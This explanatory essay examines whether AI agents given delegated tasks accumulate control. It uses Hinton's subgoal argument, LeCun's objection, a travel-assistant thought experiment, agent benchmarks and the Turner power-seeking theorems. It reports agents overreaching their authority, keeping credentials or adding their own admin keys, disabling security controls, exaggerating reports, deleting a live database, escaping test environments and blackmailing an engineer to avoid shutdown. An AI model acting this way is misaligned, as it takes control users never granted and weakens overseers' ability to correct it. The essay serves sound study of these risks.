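# Whether AI agents given delegated tasks accumulate control as a side effect

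## Delegated tasks, subgoals and Hinton's argument

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a terminal for typing commands. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent asked to book a flight searches, compares options, fills in forms and pays. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that gives it its task and permissions. Its authority is what the principal has allowed it to do, which can be narrower than what it is technically able to do. For example, an assistant with the password to an inbox can read every message there, even if its user only meant it to look for a hotel confirmation.

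Some researchers expect such systems to gather control as a side effect of doing their work well. Control means the ability to decide what happens in some domain, through access, money, computing power, information or influence over people. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Turing Award in 2018 and the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of this view. He argues that agents will seek control without being told to, because control is useful for nearly any other task. Yann LeCun, his former postdoc and another pioneer of neural networks, disagrees.

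### How an agent works through a task

*Agency and Agents*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines agency as the initiative to act. The essay points out that for years an AI in a chat window did nothing until somebody asked it for something, and that even once AI could do hours of work, a person generally had to decide what work to give it, which is no longer always the case.

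Most current agents consist of a language model inside a fairly simple program that runs in a loop. The program gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next action. The loop ends when the model marks the task complete, or when the time or money runs out. Agents are attractive because the principal only has to state the goal, and the agent works out the steps as it goes.

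Subgoals are intermediate aims that an agent adopts because they help with its task. Suppose a user asks an assistant to get her to a three-day meeting in Lisbon in March. The assistant looks for the invitation to find the dates, then checks her calendar so that the flight doesn't clash with anything else. The airline's form has a box for a passport number, which she never mentioned, so finding the number becomes another subgoal. It is probably in a scan attached to an old email, so the assistant searches her correspondence. This isn't sinister, and a human secretary would do the same. But the subgoal arose from the airline's form, and the user may not have thought about it when she made her request.

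What the assistant can do about an obstacle depends on its permissions. A personal assistant agent may hold four main kinds, and each is broader than it looks:

- Access to the calendar shows when the user is free, and also where she will be and with whom. If the assistant can edit entries as well as read them, it can accept invitations and move other people's meetings.
- Access to email can cover reading, drafting or sending. Reading alone reaches a long way, because other services send password-reset links and login codes to the inbox.
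- A payment card lets the assistant spend, up to whatever limit the user or the bank has set.
- Accounts with airlines, shops or an employer let it act under the user's name, often for as long as the login stays valid.

Permissions also differ in how long they last and whether the agent must ask before each use. A user can approve every purchase, or let the assistant buy anything under a certain sum without asking.

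In a June 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), the podcaster Steven Bartlett gave Hinton a small example. During an earlier recording, Bartlett had told an agent to order drinks to the studio. The agent went to a delivery site, picked the drinks, entered his address and card details and added a tip for the driver, and the drinks arrived a few minutes later. Hinton was struck that the agent had worked out for itself where to order from. By Bartlett's account, he had only told it to order drinks, so the agent also decided to spend a little extra of his money on the tip, which he presumably approved of.

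### Hinton's argument in his own words

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and within days was making his argument about subgoals in talks. At the EmTech Digital conference that month, he said that people have built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, but AI does not (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). He worried that sooner or later someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals. He said such a system would quickly work out that getting more control is a good subgoal because it helps with the others, and "if these things get carried away with getting more control, we're in trouble."

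Hinton's most quoted version of the argument appeared that November in Rothman's *New Yorker* profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (2023): "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control." Hinton added that the research question is how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control, and that nobody knows the answer.

He gave the fullest spoken version on 9 July 2025, when the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed him at the AI for Good summit. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) has an automatic transcript. Thompson asked how a system could turn against people's interests if nobody had designed it to. Hinton answered that to make an agent, you have to give it the ability to create subgoals. Someone travelling from Switzerland to North America, for example, has the subgoal of getting to an airport. Another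 "very obvious subgoal" is to get more power, because more power helps you achieve your other goals, "other things being equal". Survival is also a subgoal, since an agent that no longer exists can't finish anything. Hinton first called this a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them."

Hinton's description of the first step in the argument, the ability to create subgoals, changed between 2023 and 2025. At EmTech, he treated this ability mostly as something that someone might one day build into AI systems, though he noted that some versions of systems like ChatGPT already had it. By the time he spoke to Thompson, he treated it as part of what makes a system an agent.

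At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton said on 12 August 2025 that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and "to get more control" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The talk is better known for his proposed remedy, which is that developers should stop trying to dominate AI and give it something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only known case of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one.

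In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview at the T-EDGE conference published on 30 December 2025, Zhao asked Hinton whether the greater danger was AI defying humans or humans surrendering too much control. "I think it's going to be AI grabbing the control," Hinton said, and he repeated the airport example, this time with survival as the subgoal. He also described an agent as something that acts in the world, for example by using your credit card to buy things, or by talking to another agent and deciding on the best holiday for you. He finds agents "a lot more worrisome" than systems that only make suggestions.

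When Hinton returned to Ai4 in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that some of their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *Godfather of AI*, by Egan, reported that Hinton took these incidents to mean that smarter systems will have "more complex intentions" and more ability to escape control. He doubted that people could keep control simply by outthinking them. He also stressed that nobody knows what AI will be like in ten years.

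The September 2026 version is the most interesting because it allows for an AI that means well. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview with the *Atlantic* in which Hinton imagined an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide for a better world to live in, and probably didn't want to be got rid of. Greater intelligence therefore removes the danger of taking the instruction too literally, but in Hinton's view it does not reduce the problem of control. He argued that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its mission required it, and that an AI much smarter than us would often take control anyway "because that's the way to get stuff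 done."

These sources are all interviews and talks, and Hinton's reasoning hardly changes over the three and a half years they span. As evidence, he often mentions a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer after finding out that the engineer might turn it off. He takes this as a sign that the survival subgoal has already appeared. But his case is mainly an argument about what is useful to an agent, which he supports mostly with the airport example.

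### A travel assistant, step by step

Hinton has talked about assistants several times, mostly with enthusiasm. After the Nobel announcement, his university gave him his first personal assistant, a human. In late 2024, in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, he said everybody could have one if AI could do the job, and he called a world of intelligent assistants that know everything about us "the good scenario". He described his own assistant's work in June 2025, in Valence's *What Leaders Need to Understand About AI with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*. He had begun to think he might not need her, since his mailbox only ever held about thirty things to deal with. Then he woke up early one day and found hundreds, because she had been clearing the rest before he saw them. She had learned which questions he liked to answer himself, though at the start some of his former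 students had received very polite replies saying that he was busy.

Hinton was delighted, and he draws no lesson about control from this. There's no reason to think anything went wrong, but for some months another person had been deciding who reached him, and he had lost track of how much was arriving.

Hinton's darker assistant story is about superintelligence. In a June 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, he imagines a company with a very dumb chief executive, probably the son of the last one, and a very smart executive assistant. In the good version, the assistant makes the chief executive's suggestions work, and he feels great without understanding that he isn't really in control. In the bad version, the assistant wonders why the company needs the chief executive.

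The Lisbon trip can show an agent from its first permission to its last, which neither story does. The example below applies Hinton's argument to an ordinary case, but it isn't his.

With no permissions, the assistant can only search the web and send the user a list of flights. Two of the five flights it sends clash with things she has already agreed to, and she does the booking herself. If she lets it read her calendar, it can leave out flights that clash, and almost anyone would accept that trade.

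Next, the assistant needs a way to pay. It finds a good fare at eleven in the morning, but the user is in a meeting until one, and by then the fare has gone. With her card, it could have booked immediately. She'd probably agree to this too, perhaps with a limit of a few hundred euros. Then the hotel writes to ask about her arrival time, and her passport number is somewhere in her inbox, so email access would help as well.

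The next step is standing permission to act without asking. Suppose the airline cancels the user's return flight at two in the morning, while she is asleep, and the next flight has only six seats left. An assistant with standing permission can rebook her before she wakes up, whereas waiting for her approval would get her home a day late. This step hands over more control than any other, and it's also the one a frequent traveller would appreciate most.

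Up to here the user's interests and the assistant's usefulness have moved together. Every increase in control made the trip go better by her own standards, and she granted each one knowingly. Other steps would make this trip or the next one go better too:

- declining invitations that arrive for the week of the meeting, so that the dates stay free
- moving a colleague's appointment because the only cheap flight leaves at noon
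- replacing her address with its own as the contact on the airline account, so that notices reach it faster
- saving her login somewhere else, in case she changes the settings halfway through a booking
- keeping the card after she is home, because there will be other trips

Some users wouldn't mind the first of these steps, but few would accept the fourth. She objects when the assistant decides things she thinks are up to her or other people, when she can no longer see or undo what it has done, and when its access outlasts the purpose she gave it for. The steps she'd refuse don't necessarily involve more money or data than the ones she welcomed; rebooking a transatlantic flight costs far more than declining an invitation. None of her objections affect the flight search. If the assistant's only measure of success is a smooth trip, saving a spare copy of her login and reading her calendar both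 count simply as useful steps.

When an assistant reaches a step that its authority doesn't cover, it can ask for permission, manage without the step, or go ahead anyway. Hinton's prediction that AI will grab control concerns the third case. An assistant that asks and accepts refusals may still end up with a great deal of control, but all of it will have been granted by its user.

She may also have given the assistant more than she remembers. When she gets back from Lisbon, it will still have the calendar, the inbox, the card and the standing permission unless she removes them in the settings, and it doesn't have to do anything to keep them. This is retained access, meaning access that an agent still has after the step or task that required it has ended.

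### The four premises

The argument from a delegated task to an accumulation of control has four premises:

1. Capable agents form subgoals.
2. Control helps with almost any goal.
3. Real agents will therefore pursue control.
4. The control they gain will build up beyond the task.

The first is the least controversial. An agent that couldn't form subgoals would be useless for arranging a trip, and companies promote this ability when they sell agents.

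The claim that control helps with almost any goal is about the world more than about AI. It is part of a broader thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that some subgoals, such as gaining control or staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals. Theorems about idealised agents make versions of this thesis precise. Hinton's informal statement depends on the condition "other things being equal", which often isn't met in practice because getting control takes time, costs money and can annoy people. If an agent had ten minutes to book a restaurant table, seeking control would waste most of that time.

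The third premise moves the argument from what would be useful to what will happen, and Hinton spends the least time on this step. In the AI for Good interview, he goes within a few sentences from observing that more power would help an agent to concluding that agents will want it. But most office workers could do their jobs a little better if they read their colleagues' mail, and most don't, because they think it's wrong, they might get caught, or they have never considered it. The usefulness of control therefore doesn't settle whether AI agents will seek it. That depends on how developers train them and what their principals tell them.

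The last premise is that an agent keeps the control it gained for one task and adds to it in the next, unlike a traveller, who doesn't stay at the airport. When Hinton talks about systems getting "carried away", he assumes that this will happen without saying how. The Lisbon case suggests that it could happen simply because nobody revokes the permissions. Agents could then accumulate control they never pursued if their users kept granting it, so someone who rejects the third premise may still have to worry about the outcome.

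### LeCun's objection

LeCun was for years the head of AI at Meta. His best-known objection to stories of AI takeover is that the desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. The cleverest people, he argues, are rarely the ones who most want to rule. On his view, people want to dominate because they descend from social animals that competed for rank. A machine has no such ancestry, so making it more intelligent won't make it want to be in charge.

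Two related points of LeCun's come from secondhand accounts. Thompson had spoken to LeCun the day before the AI for Good interview and, according to Digital Watch, relayed his view that language models are useful tools, that they are fairly unlikely to end up at odds with us, and that engineers would have to design bad intentions into them. In the June 2025 podcast, Hinton paraphrased LeCun as thinking that people will always be in control because they build these systems and will build them to be obedient.

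The point about dominance doesn't answer Hinton, because his argument doesn't depend on AI desiring dominance. An agent can head to an airport without being fond of airports, and it can acquire a payment card without enjoying having it. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", described the escapes of summer 2026 similarly when he told Egan that the models weren't evil and were "just trying to complete their goals." Hinton makes this harder to see by repeatedly talking about what AI will "want", but each time he explains the wanting, he describes a step in a plan.

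LeCun and Hinton both separate how intelligent a system is from what it wants. LeCun says that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to rule. Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026 that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are "two very different things" (reported in Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). LeCun concludes that there's no reason to expect hostility, while Hinton concludes that there's no reason to expect loyalty.

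The suggestion that engineers will build obedient systems is a much better objection, and it bears on the third premise, that real agents will pursue control. If an agent's goal includes staying within its authority, taking the user's login without permission defeats that goal. Hinton replies that present systems aren't like that: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he told the *Atlantic*. Experiments can test whether today's agents behave this way. The maternal instincts he proposes are also a motive for developers to build in, so he too believes that design could decide the matter, though he doesn't think anyone knows how to do it yet.

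Hinton has played down the role of motives in his disagreement with LeCun. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he agreed that a main difference between them was over how capable AI already is. Hinton thought it was intelligent, while LeCun thought a cat was more intelligent. A year later, LeCun's argument for worrying less, as Thompson relayed it, still included the claim that language models can't plan. That claim is harder to defend now that agents carry out hours of work on their own.

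Without the assumption that AI agents desire dominance, it is harder for Hinton to explain why they would accumulate control beyond their tasks. An agent that desired power for its own sake would keep accumulating it indefinitely, but one that takes control only because it helps with a trip to Lisbon gains nothing from more control once the user is home. Control might still build up because nobody revoked the agent's permissions, or because its task never really ends, as with removing carbon dioxide from the air.

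## What counts as seeking control

A month after the Lisbon trip, one assistant still has the user's payment card because she never removed it. Another has hidden a copy of her login from her. Both have more control than her travel plans require, but only the second did anything to get it. Hinton predicts behaviour like the second assistant's, so evidence about the first can't confirm his prediction.

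Most of what happens between an agent and its access fits one of five descriptions:

| Label | Meaning | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Needed access | Using access that the task needs, within the agent's authority | Reading the calendar to find the dates |
| Request for more authority | Asking the principal to allow something, and waiting for the answer | Asking for the card |
| Overreach | Acting outside the agent's authority to finish a task, whether or not it gains lasting control | Moving a colleague's appointment to fit a cheap flight |
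| Retained access | Access that the agent still has after the step or task that required it has ended | Having the card after she is home |
| Power-seeking | Acting to gain or keep control beyond what the task needs and the principal has authorised | Saving the spare login |

The labels can overlap. Saving the spare login is also overreach, and it leaves the assistant with retained access. Retained access is the only label that describes a situation rather than an act.

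### Permission, authority and need

The software an agent runs on usually enforces only part of what its principal intends. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, distinguishes technical permission, meaning the platform won't stop an action, from organisational delegation, meaning somebody assigned the work. An engineer's account may let her restart every service in a company, but if she restarts another team's service unasked, she has still caused an incident. Kanchi defines a violation as an action that changes something and that the system permits but the agent's instructions don't assign.

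Under that rule, the Lisbon assistant could read all the user's private correspondence without a violation, since reading changes nothing. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, would count this as a violation. They set four boundaries on an agent's authority: the data it may look at, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue.

A task can need less or more than the user has authorized. The user may let the assistant buy anything under three hundred euros when the trip needs only a flight and a hotel. But the airline's form requires a passport number that she never told the assistant to look for. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a test of agents that administer a Linux computer, defines the minimum resources and permissions each task needs and looks for agents that exceed that minimum. In one example, the task is to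 create a user who can only read log files, and the agent also gives itself unrestricted administrator rights.

The authority D is hard to specify because principals rarely list everything they allow. The law of agency has long recognised implied authority, which, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, can cover whatever is "reasonably incidental" to what the principal expressly allowed. Finding the passport number is plausibly incidental to booking a flight, but reading ten years of email isn't. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses a different standard, under which an agent crosses the boundary when it goes beyond what the user understood she had delegated. The two standards can give different results, since a user who has never thought about how flight bookings work might be alarmed by something a lawyer would consider routine.

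An agent can overreach without causing harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Emily, who asks an agent which of her work emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but while compiling it, it also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. They were all unimportant and she loses nothing, but the agent still overreached because she had asked only for suggestions.

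An agent can also gain something at another's expense while staying within its formal limits. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents handle separate security incidents and compete for an escalation slot, which goes to the more severe incident. Each agent is allowed to set the severity of its own incident, so it can win the slot by exaggerating. Checking which agent owns which incident does not reveal this. Presumably nobody meant to authorise false entries, but catching them requires knowing how severe the incident actually was.

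### Means, ends and by-products

Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it values for what they lead to. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as a means to an agent's goals, resources and information as ways to increase that power, and self-preservation as a way to keep some of it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is also concerned with systems that "gain and maintain power in unintended ways" because of problems with their objectives, which needn't include power itself.

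Only an agent that valued control for its own sake would take a payment card it didn't need to make a booking. If control is merely a by-product, the agent does nothing to obtain or protect it and doesn't resist losing it. But a by-product can become a means to an end, as when a forgotten card becomes useful for another task that requires money.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars them from accumulating computing power, data or credentials as an end in itself. They may consider such things only as a means of following instructions. Hinton's argument requires only that agents seek control as a means to a goal, which the *Model Spec* handles with other rules. A model must have explicit authorisation to acquire resources and must ask before going beyond the scope it agreed with the user. Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models go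 further. They say the models should avoid acquiring resources, influence or capabilities beyond what the current task needs, even if a user tries to grant them an unsafe amount. By that standard, an agent can be at fault for accepting what it is offered. The definition of power-seeking in the table is narrower and wouldn't cover a gift that the principal freely made.

### What accumulation requires

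An agent accumulates control only if it has a stock of access or influence that grows across steps or tasks. If S(n) is what the agent holds after task n, then

S(n) = S(n − 1) + what it gained during task n − what it gave up or lost.

An assistant that receives one new login on every trip and never loses any has ten logins after ten trips, even if the user granted them all. An assistant that broke into a hotel's booking system on every trip but dropped the access each time would accumulate no access, despite its terrible record of conduct.

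S is better treated as an inventory than as a single number, because control is less like money than the equation implies. Access to one inbox can give an agent more control than ten logins, since password resets go through the inbox. An agent also can't hand back a passport number it has read, although somebody can delete the stored copy.

A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the program around it saves something, so an agent's lasting control is kept in account settings, stored credentials and memory files. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a test task based on this. An agent resolves support tickets and has an approved queue for passing on unfinished work, but it can take a shortcut by leaving hidden notes for its own future sessions.

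Four signs of accumulation are fairly easy to observe:

- The agent keeps credentials after the work is done. In an example from Azarm and colleagues, an agent that is configuring remote logins adds its own key to the administrator's account, so that it can get back in later.
- Its permissions widen from task to task, whether it changes them itself or obtains them from its principal.
- Oversight gets weaker, for instance because the agent has deleted logs, disabled monitoring or redirected notices that used to reach the user.
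- It ends up with money, accounts or computing power that the task didn't need.

Any of these could be an isolated event. To show accumulation, a tester would have to inventory what the agent controls before the first task and after the last one, and preferably again after a few idle weeks. Tests so far are short for this purpose. Cao and colleagues study single sessions and say they don't measure persistence across sessions. Azarm and colleagues run ten tasks in a row on the same machine, and suggest that future tests last days or weeks so that control has time to compound. Influence over people is harder to inventory, because no settings page lists the decisions a user has stopped making for herself.

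Some proposed safeguards reduce the access an agent holds. Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while its workarounds exceed the authority it had for the original task, and proposes that the surrounding system reauthorise it whenever the task changes materially. OpenAI wants every agreed scope to include a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new one. But a time limit on acting doesn't remove a saved password, so the access has to expire as well.

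### Five invented cases

Imagine an agent that compiles a company's monthly sales report. One of the databases it uses requires a password.

In the simplest case, the agent asks the sales manager for the password, and she provides it. This is a request for more authority followed by needed access, though even that is debatable. If the password also lets the agent change the sales figures, she has granted more than a report requires. And since the report is monthly, it's unclear whether the task ends when the agent delivers it. If it does, the password is retained access for the next four weeks, but if the task is to produce the report every month, the agent is between two steps of an unfinished task.

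Now suppose the agent comes across the password in an old spreadsheet, uses it once and doesn't keep it. This is overreach but not power-seeking, because the agent took no more control than the report needed and kept none of it. The manager might not even call it overreach if her team leaves the spreadsheet there so that whoever writes the report can log in. It's worth checking the session logs, though, because the agent may still be able to read the password there later.

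If the agent keeps a copy of the password in case it needs it later, this counts as power-seeking, and the result is retained access. The agent doesn't need the copy for the report, and nobody authorised it to keep one. Power-seeking here implies no ambition beyond next month's report, and office workers do the same thing when they keep passwords on sticky notes. The label applies only if the agent chose to keep the copy. If its software automatically saves everything it reads, this is only retained access, and whoever designed the memory is at fault.

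The fourth case is the most disputable. The database locks out any account that sends too many queries, so the agent creates a second account to avoid interruptions. Unless the manager has allowed this, it is overreach. Whether it is also power-seeking depends on the report's deadline and the purpose of the lock. If the report could have waited an hour, the agent gave itself spare capacity that the task didn't require. If it was due in ten minutes, one could argue that the task needed the second account, though that wouldn't make it authorised. If the lock only protects the server from heavy traffic, the agent has got around a technical limit, but if the manager relies on the lock to stop the agent, the second account also weakens her oversight. In either case, an account that is still open after the report is finished counts towards accumulation.

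Finally, the agent persuades the manager to switch off the confirmations it needs before each action. If it describes the consequences accurately and she agrees, this is a successful request for more authority. The change even has some merit, since OpenAI warns that constant requests over trivial matters can train people to approve everything. If the agent misleads her about the risks, her agreement barely counts as authorisation, and power-seeking is the better label. An agent that asks every morning until she gives in falls somewhere between the two.

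Consent is a weak test of control-seeking in any case. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond what they had asked for. In the group that wrote its own permission rules, 148 actions of this kind went through, and participants had approved 133 of them when prompted. Yan counts all 148 as overreach because they fell outside the original request. On the definition used here, approval extends the agent's authority, so the 133 would count as granted requests, even though users hadn't set out to have those things done.

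### Labels as evidence

Switching off confirmations adds more control than anything else in the five cases, but a test for overreach would miss it if the manager had agreed to it. An agent can also overreach without gaining control. Replit's coding agent overreached severely when it deleted a company's live database despite orders to change nothing, but an agent that does this gains no new access and will probably lose some of what it had. Such an incident undermines the assumption that agents stay within their authority, though it is weak evidence that they accumulate control.

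Statistics on failures need the same care. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 498 instances in which an agent went beyond the intended scope of its task, 276 in which it took a consequential step without asking, and 88 in which it bypassed or disabled security controls. The last category is the closest to evidence of accumulation, but that depends on whether the controls stayed off afterwards, which the category doesn't record.

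Power-seeking is the hardest label to apply because it refers to acting *in order to* gain or keep control, and a log of actions doesn't include the reasons for them. An agent that adds its own key to an administrator's account may be preparing to come back, but it may also be copying a step from the setup guides in its training data or have misunderstood the instructions. In the *SysAdmin* tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task and started on the next one in the queue before anyone had assigned it. An AI judge flagged some of this behaviour as power-seeking, but on reflection Azarm and colleagues attributed it to confusion. Human reviewers also rejected 11 of the judge's 51 power-seeking verdicts.

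Agents often write out their reasoning, which can help explain an action but may not reflect what produced it. For this reason, Kanchi doesn't infer intent, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues label only the type of action, not its cause. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do study causes indirectly, by comparing two versions of each task. Both versions permit the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one. If agents take the shortcut more often when it helps, its usefulness is probably part of the reason. This comparison requires many runs under controlled conditions, but after a real incident, investigators usually have one log and whatever the agent wrote at the time.

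## Theorems on why optimal plans tend to keep options open

Hinton's second premise, that control helps with almost any goal, predates his argument. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-directed AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, almost regardless of their goals. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard wording and inferred from it that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such aims. He developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Tarsney points out that power itself plays little part in the 2008 and 2012 papers. It became central in later work.

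Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, but in 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a mathematical model in which an agent allocates resources among the regions of a world. Their results depend on that particular model of the world. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) assumed much less about the world and proved that in many environments most possible goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, was partly a reply to LeCun's argument from evolution. Turner and colleagues answer that the tendency comes from the structure of the environment and does not require an inherited instinct. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later theorems of this kind build on theirs.

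### An assistant with a login to return

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard simplified model of decision-making. Such a model lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The past matters only through the current state, which the agent can see in full. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as one now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible expected reward, with later rewards discounted.

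Suppose the Lisbon trip is over and the assistant still has the user's airline login. It can return the login, which leads to a single end state, or keep it and, one step later, move to one of three end states: leaving the account alone, watching it for cheap fares, or booking the next trip. The assistant stays in whichever end state it reaches and collects that state's reward at every step.

So far the model contains no goal. To represent complete ignorance about the goal, we can draw a reward for each state independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. No real travel assistant has a goal like that, but the random draw lets us see what different goals have in common.

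Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. They write this quantity in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from some chosen distribution, R(s) is the reward it gives to state s, and V(s, γ) is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step, so that a patient agent doesn't score higher just because it adds up more rewards.

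An assistant that has handed back the login has only one future, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one uniform draw. One that has kept the login can choose among three futures, so its POWER is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

For a very patient agent, only the end states matter, and each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them require the login, so keeping it is optimal with probability 3/4. The average attainable reward after keeping the login is also 3/4, but the two figures match only because the rewards are uniformly distributed. If we square every reward, the ranking of the end states doesn't change, so the probability stays at 3/4, but the average attainable reward falls to 3/5, compared with 1/3 after handing the login back.

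Less patient agents are less inclined to keep it. Write H for the reward of handing back, K for the reward of the intermediate step in which the assistant holds the login but hasn't yet settled, and M for the best of the three end states. Keeping the login is better when

(1 − γ)K + γM > H

Since H is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent keeps the login equals the average of the left-hand side, which is 1/2 + γ/4. An agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) is as likely to hand the login back as to keep it. At γ = 0.9 the probability of keeping it is 72.5%, and it approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

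### Why the larger set usually wins

The theorems rest on a counting argument that works for any reward function, as long as we also consider the reward functions we get by reassigning the same numbers to different states. They therefore don't require uniform rewards.

The rewards 9, 4, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 9 goes to handing back in 6 of these and to a state that requires the login in the other 18, so a patient agent keeps the login in three quarters of the assignments. The same is true of any four distinct numbers.

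The general argument compares two sets of outcomes, A and B, where B contains a relabelled copy of A:

1. Take any reward function under which the best outcome in A is better than everything in B.
2. Swap the reward of each outcome in A with the reward of its counterpart in B.
3. B now has an outcome as good as the old best in A, while the rewards in A all came from B and are lower. So B wins.
4. Different reward functions remain different after the swap. For every relabelling that favours A, there is therefore a separate one that favours B.

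So B wins at least as often as A. In the 2021 theorems, "most" means only at least half of the relabellings that aren't ties. If B contains n separate copies of A, there are n swaps to choose from, and later work by Turner used this to prove a stronger bound, that B wins at least n times as often as A. The 3 to 1 ratio arises because keeping the login gives access to three copies of the single end state available after handing it back.

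In a full Markov decision process, an outcome is a pattern of visits to states, and a copy has to match the original in timing and probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make this requirement hard to meet. They avoid some of the difficulty in their broadest results, which cover agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any given end state if they can reach others. Shutdown is usually a single end state, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes within reach.

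"Power-seeking" has a much broader meaning in these theorems than in descriptions of incidents. An action counts as power-seeking relative to another if it leads to a position with at least as much POWER on average, whether or not the principal authorised the action. An assistant that accepts its user's offer of calendar access is therefore seeking power under this definition.

The theorems also don't imply that power builds up. When the assistant that kept the login settles into watching for cheap fares, it has reached an end state with no further choices, and its POWER returns to 1/2. An optimal agent keeps its options open until it is ready to use one of them. Hinton's fourth premise, that agents keep what they gain and add to it, therefore needs other support.

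Turner and colleagues also show that the optimal plan doesn't always lead to the position with more POWER. In one of their small environments, one path leads to a position from which the agent can reach three end states, and another leads to a position from which it can reach only two of them. The first position has POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet the second path is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for any agent that prefers one of the two shared end states.

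### When handing back pays better

Suppose the developers want assistants to return logins, and they raise the reward for doing so. We now draw that reward from between 0.5 and 1.5 instead of between 0 and 1, and leave the other three as they were. Half the time, the reward for handing back is above 1, so handing back is always best. When the reward is a number h between 0.5 and 1, keeping the login is better if at least one of the three other rewards exceeds h, which has probability 1 − h³. Integrating this over h from 0.5 to 1 gives a probability of 17/64, or about 27%, that keeping the login is better.

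A modest change to one reward turns a 75% tendency to keep access into a 73% tendency to give it up. The POWER values also swap. Handing back the login now averages 1 and keeping it averages 3/4, so by the formula the assistant gains power by giving up access. Turner and colleagues recognize that the measure depends on the chosen distribution, and mention one under which an inescapable end state has the most POWER.

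Their theorem survives because it applies to the whole collection of relabellings. The raised reward can go to any of the four end states:

| End state with the raised reward | Probability that a patient agent keeps the login |
|---|---|
| Handing back | 17/64 (27%) |
| Leaving the account alone | 175/192 (91%) |
| Watching for fares | 175/192 (91%) |
| Booking the next trip | 175/192 (91%) |

Three of the four relabellings still favour keeping the login, and the average over all four is still 3/4. But a developer who rewards assistants for returning logins has deliberately chosen the first row. The 2021 paper concedes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but says it may be difficult to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but the theorem doesn't show it, because counting relabellings measures how many reward functions favour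 keeping access, not how likely anyone is to use them.

Some relabellings also produce reward functions that nobody could easily specify, a point Turner raised in a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. People usually build reward functions from features, such as points for each item collected. Swapping the rewards of two arbitrary states can produce a function that no combination of those features could express. For instance, a travel company might reward on-time arrivals and low prices, but it would struggle to write down a reward for one particular arrangement of the user's inbox.

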